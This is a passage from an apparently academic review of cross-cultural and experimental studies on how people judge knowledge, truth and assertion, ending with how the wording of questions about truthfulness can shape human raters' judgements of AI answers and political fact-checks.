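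The climate stories have a more specific flaw. In the versions with friends or acquaintances, Steve hears that factory farming increases nitrous oxide emissions. Participants then judge whether he knows that those emissions accelerate climate change, which is a different claim. The stories give him almost no evidence for it, so the small effect of evidence here could mean that participants filled in the missing step or didn't notice it was missing.

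A weak contrast can't explain every such result. A professor and a demon contrast strongly as sources, yet Gonnerman and colleagues found no significant difference between them when they asked the plain question. On a scale from −7 to 7, where positive scores mean the student knows, the averages were 3.58 for the professor and 3.16 for the demon. The researchers note, however, that some participants may have thought the demon's student had good grounds after all, because a delusional person is unlikely to hit on the name of the US Secretary of State by chance and may have seen it somewhere.

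Participants may disagree with researchers about which beliefs have good reasons behind them. Mortini, in *Epistemic Justification and the Folk Conceptual Gap*, argues that most people have never learned the technical sense in which philosophers use "justified". In one large collection of English texts, 91% of the uses of "justified belief" came from philosophical writing. Outside philosophy, people mostly use "justified" for actions and emotions. Someone who says that a father is "justified" in believing his accused daughter innocent may mean that he ought to stand by her.

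Mortini's criticism concerns experiments that ask participants whether a belief is justified. The vignettes about Steve avoid that word and describe his evidence instead, so the criticism doesn't directly undermine them. But it does apply to asking participants how justified Steve is, which is the obvious way to check whether the evidence differed enough.

Mortini suggests asking whether a belief is reasonable or rational given the available evidence. He admits this isn't perfect, because "reasonable" can also mean sensible in practice, and some philosophers deny that justification is a matter of evidence. For Steve, the question could be how strongly the things he has read or heard suggest that Galactic Pulse exists. If participants give the six grounds similar ratings, the experiment has not tested whether evidence matters. If they rate several high-quality studies far above a few acquaintances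 and still say "knows" almost equally often, evidence has little weight in these judgements.

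## Cultural differences in weighing claims, and questionnaires about knowledge

The experiment about Steve involved only Americans. The best-known evidence that cultures might have different theories of knowledge comes from a different kind of judgement. Psychologists asked Chinese and American students how strongly they believed research findings that seemed to conflict.

### A middle way or one right side

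Peng and Nisbett (1999), in *Culture, Dialectics, and Reasoning About Contradiction*, argue that Chinese and Western cultures have different habits for dealing with contradiction. Chinese tradition treats the world as always changing and full of opposites, so people who hear two conflicting claims look for a "middle way" in which each contains some truth. Peng and Nisbett call this dialectical thinking. They expect Westerners to decide which claim is right and reject the other, because Western tradition follows Aristotle's rule that no statement is both true and false.

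In their most relevant experiment, 102 students at the University of Michigan and 136 at Beijing University read short reports of research on five topics. One report described a social psychologist's claim that young adults who feel close to their families have more satisfying social relationships. The opposing report described a developmental psychologist's claim that children with weaker family ties are generally more mature. The two reports suggest opposite views of close family ties, but both could be true. Some students read one report on each topic and others read both. All rated how much they believed each report they read, from 1 to 9.

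Among students who read only one report per topic, Americans and Chinese found the same report in each pair more plausible on average. American students who read both reports believed the more plausible ones more strongly than students who had seen no opposing report, and their belief in the less plausible ones didn't change. Chinese students who read both believed the more plausible reports less and the less plausible ones more, so the two ratings moved closer together.

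Peng and Nisbett consider both patterns mistaken, because in each case people believed a claim more after seeing evidence that didn't support it. The Americans believed a claim more after seeing evidence against it, and the Chinese students rated an implausible claim higher after reading evidence for a more plausible one.

An opposing report raised belief in a plausible claim in one country and lowered it in the other, which is the kind of result the cultural theory predicts. This looks like a difference in how students weigh claims, because if one country's students were simply readier to believe research reports, their ratings would be higher whether or not they saw the opposing report. But Peng and Nisbett averaged the five topics together, so we can't tell whether the difference appeared in each.

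They also explain the result by heuristics rather than theories. They suggest that Americans use the rule that one side must be right, and that Chinese people use the rule that both sides might be. Such a rule would amount to a cultural theory if everyone in the culture applied it to every conflict, but the heuristics model describes people better if they apply it only to some.

A rating near the middle of the scale is ambiguous too. A student who gives both reports a 5 may think each is partly true, or she may think only one is true and have no idea which. Only the first belief reflects an unusual view of truth, and the experiment didn't distinguish between the two.

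### Later tests of the difference

Peng and Nisbett found a larger difference when they asked 32 Chinese and 34 American graduate students about mothers whose daughters reject their values. Among the Chinese students, 72% saw fault on both sides and proposed a compromise, compared with 26% of the Americans. Mercier (2011), in *On the Universality of Argumentative Reasoning*, replies that the Chinese participants may have had more sympathy for the mothers, in which case the result would reflect a difference in family values rather than in reasoning.

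Mercier has another explanation for the ratings of research reports. People who care about a topic examine the arguments and often conclude that one is better, while people who don't care rely on simple cues, such as who is making the claim. A social psychologist and a developmental psychologist seem about equally qualified, so an uninterested reader rates their claims about equally. If the five topics interested the Americans more, this would produce both patterns without any cultural difference in how people treat contradiction.

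This is a version of the heuristics model, in which interest in the topic determines the rule. Mercier cites preliminary data in its favour. By varying how interesting the topics were, he and his colleagues could get Western participants to rate both claims equally and Chinese participants to favour the stronger one. He and others later tested Chinese and French participants in *Do Easterners and Westerners Treat Contradiction Differently?* (2015). They examined alternative interpretations of two of the 1999 experiments and added a new experiment. Overall, the two groups behaved similarly and didn't show the differences that Peng and Nisbett had reported.

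People may also respond differently when the conflict involves their own opinion. In *Dealing with contradiction in a communicative context*, Van der Henst tested Japanese and French participants whose view someone else had challenged, and both groups favoured their own position. This counts against a general East Asian preference for compromise, though defending one's own opinion differs from a student's task of comparing two strangers' findings.

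Another possibility is that East Asians overlook contradictions. Lee and Johnson-Laird (2006), in *Are There Cross-Cultural Differences in Reasoning?*, gave students in Hong Kong and at Princeton sets of statements that seemed consistent but weren't. Hong Kong students recognised the inconsistency only 15% of the time in Chinese and 23% in English, and Princeton students only 11%. These results give no sign that Hong Kong students were worse at noticing inconsistencies, though the samples were small, with 20 students in each place. Peng and Nisbett's claim, however, concerns what people do about a contradiction they have noticed.

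Lee and Johnson-Laird's other experiment is more useful for comparing the models. In one puzzle, students had to explain why a pilot did not die, given that if a pilot falls from a plane without a parachute, he dies. They could deduce that he didn't fall without a parachute, or draw on experience and suggest that the plane was on the ground. In Hong Kong, 9 of the 10 students who had just finished a logic task gave mostly deductive answers, compared with 7 of the 20 who had not. At Princeton the figures were 9 out of 11 and 4 out of 10. The paper's text and table give different sizes for these groups, so the proportions are uncertain, but having just done a logic task seems to have affected the answers more than where the students lived.

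Some of the evidence is favourable. *Cultural Differences in Expectations of Change and Tolerance for Contradiction* (2010), a review that Peng co-wrote, concludes that many studies have replicated and extended the core finding, but it defines that finding broadly, as a difference in how far people see the world as contradictory and constantly changing. Someone could see the world that way and still judge two research reports as an American would. A recent meta-analysis by Julie Spencer-Rodgers, Peng and others, described in PsyPost's *East Asian countries lead the world in embracing contradiction and change*, also covers something broader. It compares countries' average scores for the "dialectical self", which is about how people see themselves, and much of Africa and South Asia is underrepresented.

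Other recent comparisons of the United States and China have had mixed results and mostly concern other abilities. University students in *Investigating cross-cultural differences in reasoning, vision, and social cognition through replication* showed few of the differences earlier researchers had reported. None of the tasks in *US-China differences in cognition and perception across 12 tasks* involves conflicting claims. Students and internet users may also not represent their cultures well. In *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024) object on methodological grounds to treating Many Labs 2, a large replication project, as evidence that culture makes little difference.

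The cultural difference in how people rate conflicting reports is too uncertain to support the idea that different cultures have separate theories of truth. Mercier's explanation also needs better evidence, because failing to find a cultural difference doesn't show that interest in the topic caused the original difference.

### Whether anyone knows the answer

Karlsson and Allwood (2018), in *Cultural Differences in Answerability Judgments*, made a larger comparison, without conflicting reports, of whether people think a question has a known answer. They surveyed 600 people in each of China, India and Sweden. Participants answered six difficult questions, such as whether radiation from mobile phones is dangerous and whether the polar ice will melt within 500 years. They could choose "yes", "no", "I don't know, but I am sure somebody else knows" or "nobody can answer that question".

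Swedes chose "nobody can answer that question" significantly more often than Chinese or Indian participants on all six questions. The reported test statistics correspond to correlations between country and answer of about 0.10 to 0.24. Chinese and Indian participants rated themselves more confident in their answers than Swedes did on every question except the one about storing nuclear waste.

This result matters for folk epistemology because people who agree about the world could disagree about how much evidence it takes to know something. A Swede with a strict standard might say that nobody knows whether mobile phones are dangerous, even if she has read the same articles as someone in India who says scientists know. But the difference could have other causes. Karlsson and Allwood suggest that people in China and India may have more faith in what groups can achieve, or think of more ways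 to answer a question. They also mention saving face and more authoritarian schooling, but they tested none of these explanations.

The three samples differed in more than nationality. A marketing firm recruited the Chinese participants, and the Swedes came from a pool of volunteers for psychological research. The Indian participants came from the online work platform Mechanical Turk and answered in English. Women made up 72% of the Swedish sample and 19% of the Indian one. Volunteers for research might be unusually aware of how much scientists don't know.

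Even with perfectly matched samples, the result would show only that Swedes are more willing to say that nobody knows. In the theory model, a difference in the constant could explain this even if every weight were the same. To find a difference in weights, researchers would need to vary something about the questions. They could tell some participants that experts agree and others that experts disagree, then see whether this affects answers more in Sweden than in China.

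### Asking people directly about knowledge

Education researchers have tried to measure folk epistemology more directly, by asking people whether they agree with general statements about knowledge. Marlene Schommer's *Effects of Beliefs About the Nature of Knowledge on Comprehension* (1990) introduced an influential questionnaire of this type. Students use a five-point scale to rate their agreement with 63 statements, such as "Truth is unchanging" and "Most words have one clear meaning".

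Researchers then use factor analysis to look for a few beliefs that could explain the many answers. They look for patterns in the correlations between statements, whereas cultural consensus theory uses the same method to find patterns in the agreement between people. If students who agree that truth is unchanging also tend to agree that scientists can find it, both statements may reflect a belief that knowledge is certain.

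A statement's loading measures how closely it follows a belief. Researchers estimate loadings from these correlations much as they estimate competences from the agreement between people. With dozens of statements and several beliefs, a computer searches for the loadings that best fit the correlations, and the researcher decides how many factors to keep and what to call them.

Schommer expected five factors and found four: the beliefs that knowledge is certain, that it is simple, that learning happens quickly or not at all, and that ability is fixed at birth. The fifth, trust in authority, did not appear. She had sorted the statements into 12 groups and analysed the groups rather than the individual statements, so her sorting influenced the result.

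Barbara Hofer and Paul Pintrich criticised this procedure in *The Development of Epistemological Theories* (1997) and also argued that beliefs about ability and the speed of learning are not beliefs about knowledge. They proposed four dimensions instead: how certain knowledge is, how simple it is, where it comes from and how people justify claims to know. In their view, a person's beliefs on these dimensions are connected and form something like a theory.

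Factors found in questionnaire answers from one country often fail to reappear in another. When Kwok-wai Chan and Robert Elliott gave a version of Schommer's questionnaire to trainee teachers in Hong Kong in 2002, they found a factor for trust in authority and experts but none for simple knowledge. This is weak evidence that people in Hong Kong organise their beliefs about knowledge differently, as the cultural theory would predict, because the factors may be unstable even within one country. Teresa DeBacker and colleagues found in 2008 that the expected factors of Schommer's questionnaire and two related questionnaires fitted the answers of American students poorly.

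Unstable factors can result from flaws in the questionnaire, such as vague statements or poor translation. They could also mean that most people have no settled beliefs about such general questions. A person who is asked whether truth is unchanging may think of arithmetic one day and nutrition advice the next.

### Small resources instead of stable beliefs

David Hammer and Andrew Elby develop this last possibility in *On the Form of a Personal Epistemology* (2002). They argue that people have many small ideas about knowledge, called epistemological resources, and that different situations activate different ones. A child who knows what is for dinner because her mother told her is treating knowledge as something that one person passes to another. When the same child guesses that she is getting a present, because her birthday is near and her father is hiding something, she is treating knowledge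 as something she can work out for herself. Both ideas are useful, but neither is her theory of knowledge.

Seth Rosenberg, Hammer and Jessica Phelan described a classroom example in 2006. A group of American pupils aged about 13 had to explain the rock cycle, the process by which one type of rock turns into another. At first they searched their worksheets for terms and tried to put them in order, without asking whether the result made sense. Their teacher then told them to start from what they knew rather than from the worksheets. The pupils began to build a story about a volcano whose lava cools into rock, and to question steps that didn't follow.

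A questionnaire might have recorded these pupils as believing that science is a collection of facts from authorities, and a few minutes later as believing the opposite. Hammer and Elby argue that the pupils had both resources from the start, and that the teacher's remark changed which one they used. Such a quick change would be hard to explain if the pupils had first needed to give up one theory and learn another.

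In the heuristics model, the worksheet and the teacher's remark would affect which rule a pupil uses. The two accounts differ in that a resource is an idea about knowledge and need not be a rule for deciding whether a claim is true. But both imply that answers to a general questionnaire will be a poor guide to what someone does with a particular claim.

Those who think people hold stable beliefs about knowledge can reply that the pupils may only have done as they were told. A pupil can believe that science consists of facts from experts and still make up a story when her teacher asks for one. They can also cite evidence that questionnaire answers predict behaviour. Schommer had students write a conclusion for a text, and those who believed more strongly that knowledge is certain wrote conclusions that were too absolute. If beliefs about knowledge depended entirely on the situation, the students'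 answers to general statements should not have predicted how they wrote their conclusions.

Many defenders also accept that beliefs differ between academic subjects. In Hofer's 2000 study, students regarded knowledge in science as more certain than knowledge in psychology. Accepting this variation makes the defenders' position more realistic but also closer to the heuristics model, since a belief that applies only in certain subjects depends on the case. Hammer and Elby allow that resources can settle into stable patterns. The two sides still disagree about what happens when the subject stays the same and the situation changes, as in the lesson about rocks. A good test would follow the same pupils through several lessons on one subject and compare how much each pupil changes with how much pupils differ from one another.

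### Three explanations for a difference between countries

Suppose that agreement with "Truth is unchanging" averages 3.0 in country A and 3.6 in country B, on a scale from 1 to 5. People in B may hold a theory in which truth is more fixed. Or they may be more willing to agree with any statement, which survey researchers call acquiescence. People in both countries may also use the same two rules, but at different rates. If people who think of school science answer 4.5 on average and those who think of politics answer 2.0, the country averages will be 3.0 and 3.6 when 40% of people in A and 64% in B think of school science and the rest think of politics.

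The table shows the difference that each explanation predicts between B and A for three versions of the statement. The numbers are invented.

| Statement | Different theory | Readier to agree | Same rules, different rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Truth is unchanging" | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| "Truth often changes" | −0.6 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| "In school science, truth is unchanging" | +0.6 | +0.6 | 0 |

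Responses to the original statement can't show which explanation is correct. Reversing the statement reveals acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Naming a topic shows whether groups hold different theories or use the same rules at different rates.

Researchers usually begin with a more general check for measurement invariance, meaning that a questionnaire works the same way in each group. A simple model of one answer is:

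answer = τ + λ·b + noise

Here *b* is the strength of a person's belief, λ is the statement's loading, and τ is the expected answer when *b* is zero. Configural invariance means that the same statements belong to the same factors in both countries. Metric invariance also requires each statement to have the same λ in both, and scalar invariance further requires the same τ. A difference in average answers reflects a difference in average belief only if scalar invariance holds. The Hong Kong results did not meet even configural invariance, so comparing average scores on Schommer's factors between Hong Kong and the United States would make little sense.

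A questionnaire can pass all three checks and still mislead. If agreeing with a statement always raises the score, people who agree with everything look like people with a stronger belief. The international PISA survey of 15-year-olds had this weakness in 2015, when it measured beliefs about scientific knowledge with six statements, such as that ideas in science sometimes change. The checks can also miss differences in how often people use the same rules. If thinking of school science raises agreement with every statement about certainty in proportion to the statement's loading, a country where more people think of school science will seem to have a stronger belief in certainty.

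Some people also avoid the ends of a scale. Chuansheng Chen, Shin-ying Lee and Harold Stevenson found in 1995 that Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the midpoint more often than North American students did, though the differences were small and barely affected comparisons of averages. A constant preference for the midpoint can't explain Peng and Nisbett's results, because it would affect students who read one report as much as those who read two. A habit of moving to the midpoint when the evidence conflicts could explain why the Chinese ratings converged, but not why the Americans became more convinced.

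Translation is another possible cause. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Western researchers can and should be accessing Eastern samples*, compared answers to different translations and found noticeable differences, most of which they judged acceptable. Even a small shift caused by translation matters when the difference between countries is also small.

Evidence that the same person can switch between cultural habits would favour the view that people in different countries use the same rules at different rates. Wang (2025), in *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural*, argues that some cultural differences appear within the same people, depending on which habits a situation activates. However, such switching is hard to produce reliably. In six experiments in Hong Kong, reminding people of one culture or the other did not change how they explained behaviour.

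Karlsson and Allwood's results have the same three possible explanations. Swedes may have a stricter standard for knowing, or Chinese and Indian participants may be reluctant to choose an answer as blunt as "nobody". Or people in all three countries may use the same two rules at different rates. One rule is that experts will have worked out the answer, and the other is that nobody knows while experts disagree. Asking how many experts could answer the question, on a scale from none to all, would let reluctant participants express doubt less bluntly. Asking the same people about some topics on which they know experts agree and some on which they know experts disagree would show whether the gap between countries depends on the topic.

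## What "true" means, and when one may assert something, in different languages

Two raters can disagree about an answer just because they understand the word "true" differently, even if they share a theory of truth and use the same rules of thumb. In the Gettier experiments, the Bengali verb for "know" may have made one group look different from the others. The words for "true", "believe" or "know" could have the same effect in any language, including English.

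The Norwegian philosopher Arne Næss began this kind of research by interviewing about 300 people, and published the results in 1938. He asked people without philosophical training what all true things have in common. Their answers varied widely, and no single idea of truth dominated. Reuter and Brun (2021), in *Empirical Studies on Truth and the Project of Re-engineering Truth*, object that people can use a word well and still define it badly. Reuter (2024), in *The ambiguity of "true" in English, German, and Chinese*, adds that Næss didn't control what his participants were thinking about, so one may have had arithmetic in mind and another the weather.

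### Answers that fit the evidence but not the facts

Reuter and Brun instead gave English speakers a short story and asked whether a character's answer was true or false. In one story, Robert tells Anne that Jill is at a party, because Jill told him a few hours earlier that she would go. But Jill has changed her plans and isn't there. In the other, Maria says that she has a certain Rolex in her safe, unaware that a burglar has stolen it. About 60% of participants called Robert's answer true, and 57% said the same of Maria's. Only 8 of the 91 participants were unsure.

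The researchers then reversed the stories, so that the answers fitted the facts but not what the characters had learned. Robert forgets that Jill told him she wasn't coming to the party and says that she is there. He turns out to be right, and 65% called his answer true, while 24% called it false. Maria forgets that she bought the Rolex and says that she doesn't have one in her safe. She is also right, because a burglar has taken it, but 54% called her answer false and 35% called it true.

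Reuter and Brun conclude that "true" is ambiguous. In one sense a statement is true if it agrees with the facts, which philosophers call correspondence. In the other it is true if it fits the speaker's other beliefs, which is a form of coherence. (Philosophers who defend coherence theories of truth usually have a much larger body of beliefs in mind than one person's.)

Participants may have taken "true" to mean "truthful", and meant only that Robert and Maria weren't lying. To test this, Reuter and Brun first asked some participants whether Maria had answered to the best of her knowledge. Of these, 51% then called her answer true, compared with 71% of those who weren't asked. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.085), but it suggests that concern for Maria's honesty explains some of the answers, though probably not all. When the researchers replaced "true" with "correct",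 which has no related word for honesty, 45% still said "yes".

Responses to the reversed Rolex story are also hard to explain by honesty. Maria has sincerely forgotten the watch and is right about the safe, so her answer is honest and accurate. The 54% who called it false may have been thinking of how badly it fitted her past. But the story contains a negative answer, a lapse of memory and a burglary, so some participants may have lost track of it.

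### The same stories in German and Mandarin

Reuter and Brun gave each participant only one story, so their results don't rule out that some people always go by the facts and others always go by the speaker's beliefs. Reuter gave each participant two stories to find out whether the same person would switch between the two. In the party story, Tom told Maria he would be at the party, so she says he is there, but he has changed his plans. In the sugar story, Jennifer gives the chemical formula for sugar that her father taught her, and it turns out to be wrong.

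The table shows how many participants called each answer true. The last column follows from the others by subtraction.

| Language | Participants | Party answer "true" | Sugar answer "true" | "True" for the party only | "True" for sugar only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 79 | 47% | 13% | 29 people | 2 people |
| German | 80 | 51% | 13% | 34 people | 3 people |
| Mandarin | 79 | 72% | 30% | 37 people | 4 people |

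Between 37% and 47% of participants in each language called Maria's answer true and Jennifer's false. Very few did the opposite. If people had switched through carelessness, about as many should have switched in each direction. Reuter found a similar pattern in English with another pair of stories, in which a scientist is wrong either about where a device is or about the distance to a galaxy. About 63% called the answer about the device true, compared with 30% for the answer about the galaxy.

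Reuter takes the switching as evidence that one person can use "true" in both senses. The heuristics model could describe it equally well, since people may apply different rules to everyday and scientific topics. The theory model could also explain it, because Tom is the best possible source on his own plans, while Jennifer's father may know little chemistry. People who count an answer as true when the speaker has very good evidence for it could call Maria's answer true and Jennifer's false by the same standard. Reuter accepts that the reliability of the source might matter, as might the topic and the stakes. He suggests making the father an expert on chemistry, which would directly test whether the source's reliability explains the switching.

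Mandarin speakers said "true" more often in both stories, with figures about 1.1 higher than the English ones on the log-odds scale in each. The gap between the two stories was similar across languages, at about 1.8 in English, 2.0 in German and 1.8 in Mandarin. In the theory model, the apparent cultural difference is therefore in the constant rather than in any weight.

Reuter suggests that Chinese ideas of truth may put more emphasis on authenticity. A simpler explanation is that the answer options, 真的 (*zhēnde*) and 假的 (*jiǎde*), can also mean "real" and "fake", so participants may have been reluctant to call an honest mistake 假的. He also points out that Mandarin has several other expressions for "true" or "correct", and one of them might have produced lower figures. All the Mandarin speakers lived outside China, and Reuter didn't test the differences between languages statistically because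 he ran the experiments at different times. The figures are therefore weak evidence about what people in China mean by truth.

### Six ways of asking whether something is true

Reuter locates the ambiguity in sentences such as "It is true that Tom is at the party", but his participants answered a question about Maria's answer. In *Truth and Perspective*, Ricciardi and Reuter (2025) showed that this difference matters a great deal. They gave 435 English speakers either the party story or a similar one about a man who was supposed to be in Boston, and each person answered one of six questions. The table combines the two stories and uses the party story's wording.

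| Question | "Yes" |
|---|---|
| Did Maria speak in a true way about the subject matter? | 90% |
| Has Maria said the truth? | 74% |
| Is Maria's answer true? | 41% |
| Is it true what Maria said? | 40% |
| Is the statement enclosed within quotation marks true? | 17% |
| Is it true that Tom is at the party? | 3% |

All these participants had correctly answered a separate question about whether Tom was at the party, so they agreed about the facts, and nearly all used "it is true that" to describe them. The other sense appeared mainly when the question mentioned Maria. Of the people who answered "yes", 76% said they had taken the character's perspective, compared with 16% of those who answered "no".

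Ricciardi and Reuter consider four explanations. The word "true" may have two meanings. It may instead have one meaning that always depends on someone's information, either the speaker's or the participant's. Participants may add "as far as she knew" for the occasion, perhaps out of charity towards an honest speaker. Or they may confuse "true" with "truthful". The researchers propose testing the last explanation in languages with no equivalent of "truthful", but do not yet see a clear way to distinguish the other three.

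For someone who writes questions for raters, the range from 3% to 90% matters more than which of these explanations is right. Linguists face the same problem, because they often ask people whether sentences are true. Cremers, Fricke and Onea (2023) say in *The importance of being earnest* that there is no standard way of asking.

### How ambiguity can pass for cultural variation

Suppose people in countries A and B all agree that, in the party story, Tom is absent and Maria had good reason to expect him. When they read "Is Maria's answer true?", 30% of people in A and 70% in B take the question to be about whether her answer fits what she knew. The rest take it to be about whether Tom is there. Then 30% in A and 70% in B will answer "yes", and a researcher could easily conclude that the two cultures have different theories of truth.

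A researcher could expose the mistake by asking separately whether Tom is at the party and whether Maria had good reason for her answer. People in the different countries will agree on both questions if they differ only in how they understand the word "true". If they have different theories of what makes a statement true, some difference should remain even when the wording makes clear which sense is meant.

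Ambiguity is harder to tell apart from heuristics, because the formula for the heuristics model also describes a population in which people understand a word in several senses. Once everyone understands the question in the same way, ambiguity can no longer explain why their answers differ, but heuristics still can. People who agree that they are judging whether a claim matches the facts can still use different shortcuts, such as going by the speaker's confidence, when they don't know the facts.

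A dispute about what names refer to may have involved this confusion. In experiments by Machery and others, a character, Ivy, says that Tsu Ch'ung Chih was a great astronomer, unaware that people have wrongly credited him with someone else's achievement. Between 33% and 44% of participants in four countries called her claim true. The researchers took such answers to mean that, for these participants, the name refers to whoever fits the description. Ricciardi and Reuter suspect that many of these participants were only judging the claim from Ivy's point of view. When Michael Devitt and Nicolas Porot used a task with no character in it, 95% of participants answered "false".

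### Whether one may say something that turns out to be false

People might also call Maria's answer true because they think she was right to give it. Philosophers disagree about when people may assert something. Some say the claim must be true or the speaker must know it. Others require only a justified belief, and a few allow people to assert whatever they believe.

Kneer (2021), in *Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan*, tested these views in English, German and Japanese. His first experiment used a version of the story about Bob and Jill's car. For half the participants, Jill had switched to a German car, so Bob's justified belief that she drives an American one was false. Participants judged whether Bob, if asked, should say that Jill drives an American car. Kneer analysed the answers of 143 people in the United States, 158 in Germany and 160 in Japan.

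Even when Bob's belief that Jill still had an American car was false, 80% of American, 75% of German and 83% of Japanese participants said that he should say it. More people approved when the belief was true, including all the German participants. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

In the second experiment, a woman at an airport asks Carlos which gate the flight to Paris leaves from, and he tells her it is gate 24. Depending on the version, he has either found the flight on the departures list or failed to find it and followed a hunch. The table gives the percentage of participants who approved of what he said; there were 575 in all.

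| Country | Carlos found the flight on the list | Carlos had a hunch |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 96% | 12% |
| Germany | 99% | 7% |
| Japan | 96% | 2% |

It made no significant difference whether Kneer asked if Carlos "should have said" this or if it "was appropriate" to say it. He concludes that people in all three countries require good reasons for an assertion but don't require it to be true.

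Evidence made a far larger difference here than it did to judgements of "knows" in the experiment about Steve. But a departures list and a hunch differ much more than any of Steve's grounds did, so this doesn't prove that evidence matters more for assertion than for knowledge. Carlos also states his hunch as a plain fact, and participants who disapproved might have accepted "I'm not sure, but try gate 24".

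Philosophers who think that assertions must be true can reply that participants were excusing Bob. People often use "should" to mean what makes sense given the information someone has. We might say that a doctor should have prescribed a drug even though it later harmed the patient. Asking participants separately whether Bob's statement was a mistake and whether he was to blame for it would help to test this reply. Kneer also notes that some earlier American experiments supported a stricter norm.

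The similarity between the countries counts against the idea that Americans, Germans and Japanese people have very different standards for when someone may assert something. It is weaker evidence of a universal norm, and Kneer himself considers that conclusion premature. Each experiment used one story, and only about 70 or 80 people in each country read the version in which Bob was wrong, so a real difference of 10 points could have gone unnoticed. People everywhere could also have produced these results by using the same heuristic, such as approving of anyone who had checked.

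If most people approve of well-supported statements that turn out to be false, the wording of a question about truth could determine whether their answers reflect that approval. This might explain why results were similar across countries in Kneer's experiments but seemed to differ across languages in Reuter's. But the stories also differed, so testing this explanation would require asking both questions about the same story in each language.

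### "Think", "believe" and the two Japanese verbs for "know"

Vignettes about knowledge usually say what a character thinks or believes, and these words can also imply more than the researcher intends. In *To Believe Is Not to Think*, Van Leeuwen, Weisman and Luhrmann (2021) asked 344 people in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu to complete 25 sentences with "thinks" or "believes", or the nearest pair of verbs in Fante, Thai, Mandarin or Bislama. At all five sites, people chose "believes" more often for religious claims than for facts, such as that Brazil is in South America. The effect was about three times as large in Thailand as in Ghana. Another 388 people filled the gap with their own words, and the same difference appeared at every site.

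The content of the sentences could explain these results, so the researchers kept the content the same in a third experiment. Kerry and Terry both refuse aspirin for their headaches. Kerry learned at medical school that aspirin doesn't cure headaches, while Terry learned it from her church. Participants were more likely to write that Terry "believes" aspirin is not a cure. The difference was significant at every site except rural Ghana, though it seemed to be present in a small follow-up with Ghanaian students.

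Van Leeuwen and colleagues conclude that people in many cultures recognise religious belief as a different attitude from ordinary belief. A more modest explanation is that people have learned which verb goes with religious settings, and a church is a religious setting even when the claim is about aspirin. The sites also aren't fully independent, because Bislama is a creole based on English and takes its verbs *ting* and *bilif* from "think" and "believe". The results from Thailand and China are therefore better evidence that the distinction isn't specific to English or Christianity.

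The researchers chose each pair of verbs to show a parallel contrast and didn't expect exact translations. This is a problem for anyone who needs one. If a story in one language says that Bob "thinks" Jill drives an American car, and the translation uses a verb closer to religious faith, participants may judge that Bob cares less about evidence. They could then deny that he knows for a reason unrelated to their standard for knowledge.

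Japanese shows the difficulty especially clearly because it has two everyday verbs that translators usually render as "know", *shitte-iru* and *wakatte-iru*. The second comes from a verb that can also mean "understand". The philosopher Masaharu Mizumoto has tested both verbs with Japanese speakers and argues that they are not interchangeable, since people's judgements about the same case can depend on which verb the question uses. The same group might therefore agree with Americans on one verb and differ on the other. Researchers would then need to decide which verb to compare with "know" before they could sensibly ask whether "the Japanese" have the American theory of knowledge.

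Comparing the two verbs within Japan would also be a useful control. If they differ as much as Japan and another country do, the translator's choice of verb could have produced the apparent cultural difference. According to Reuter, Mizumoto's 2022 study suggests that the use of words for "true" also varies by language, with moral and political considerations influencing it more in Japanese than in English.

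### What a question about truthfulness asks a rater

OpenAI defined "truthful" for its raters, which rules out some misunderstandings. A company that leaves the word undefined, or translates only the label on the rating scale, risks more of them. Suppose an assistant says that a museum opens on Mondays and cites the museum's own website, but the website is out of date. The question "Is it true that the museum opens on Mondays?" is about the museum. "Did the assistant tell the truth?" could also be about whether the assistant reported its source faithfully. A careful English-speaking rater could answer "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second.

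The difference may be smaller for AI models than for Maria, because readers can easily adopt her point of view, whereas some raters may not think an assistant has one. Nobody in Ricciardi and Reuter's experiment judged an AI model, so the figures of 3% and 74% don't directly apply to them.

Translation can change the question further. Reuter cites a database of word meanings in which 38 languages have a single word for "true" and "certain". He thinks such a word probably expresses fit with existing beliefs more than agreement with the facts. That doesn't follow, because speakers can separate two ideas without having a word for each, as English speakers do when they use "right" for both accuracy and morality. The overlap could still affect ratings. If a rater's language uses one word for both, "Which answer is more true?" may sound partly like "Which answer is more certain?", which would give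 "I'm sure the capital of Vanuatu is Luganville" an advantage before she considers the facts.

Wyatt and Ulatowski, in *Looking across languages*, say that very few studies have examined truth in more than one language, and Reuter's cover only three languages. Companies that employ raters in dozens of countries therefore can't assume that a low rating for truthfulness means the same thing in all of them. Even when everyone reads the instructions in English, some raters may take "truthful" to mean the same as the nearest word in their first language.

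## Paid raters and readers checking statements and AI texts

Experiments with real statements and AI answers resemble the work that produces training data more closely than vignettes do. But they are harder to interpret, since a rater who hasn't been told the facts may rely on a cue only because they have no better evidence.

### Workers checking political statements

Soprano (2023), in *In Crowd Veritas*, reports an experiment in which 302 US workers on Mechanical Turk judged the truthfulness of 180 American and Australian political statements. Professional fact-checkers had already given a verdict on each one. The workers could use a search engine to find evidence, and they also rated their confidence and how much they liked the speaker. Soprano and his colleagues registered their hypotheses before collecting data.

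To compare the workers with the fact-checkers, Soprano converted all verdicts to −1 for false, 0 for anything in between and 1 for true. A worker's error is her verdict minus the fact-checkers', so a positive error means that she overestimated the statement's truthfulness. The average error was 0.33, or a third of a level. Workers overestimated statements more when they liked the speaker (a rank correlation of 0.25). Workers who were more confident in their judgements also had larger errors (0.20).

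Several other predictions failed. Soprano found no evidence that a worker's score on a test of short, tricky puzzles was related to bias. The result for trust in politics fell short of the strict threshold that he had set because he was testing seven hypotheses. An earlier data set had suggested that Republicans overestimated statements from their own side in particular, but in the new data it made no detectable difference whether the worker and the speaker had the same politics. Soprano also expected workers with a stronger belief in science to be more accurate. They were less accurate, and only in an analysis that included the other traits as well. (One line of his summary lists this as a confirmed prediction, but the statistics show the opposite.)

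The result for confidence may not mean that confident workers were less accurate. Soprano defines the size of a worker's error as the average distance between her verdicts and the fact-checkers', whether she was too high or too low. The figures for the earlier data set don't fit this definition. There, workers' average errors had a mean of 0.32 and a standard deviation of 0.42, while the sizes had a mean of 0.42 and a standard deviation of 0.31. Adding the squares gives almost the same total for both:

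0.32² + 0.42² ≈ 0.28

0.42² + 0.31² ≈ 0.27

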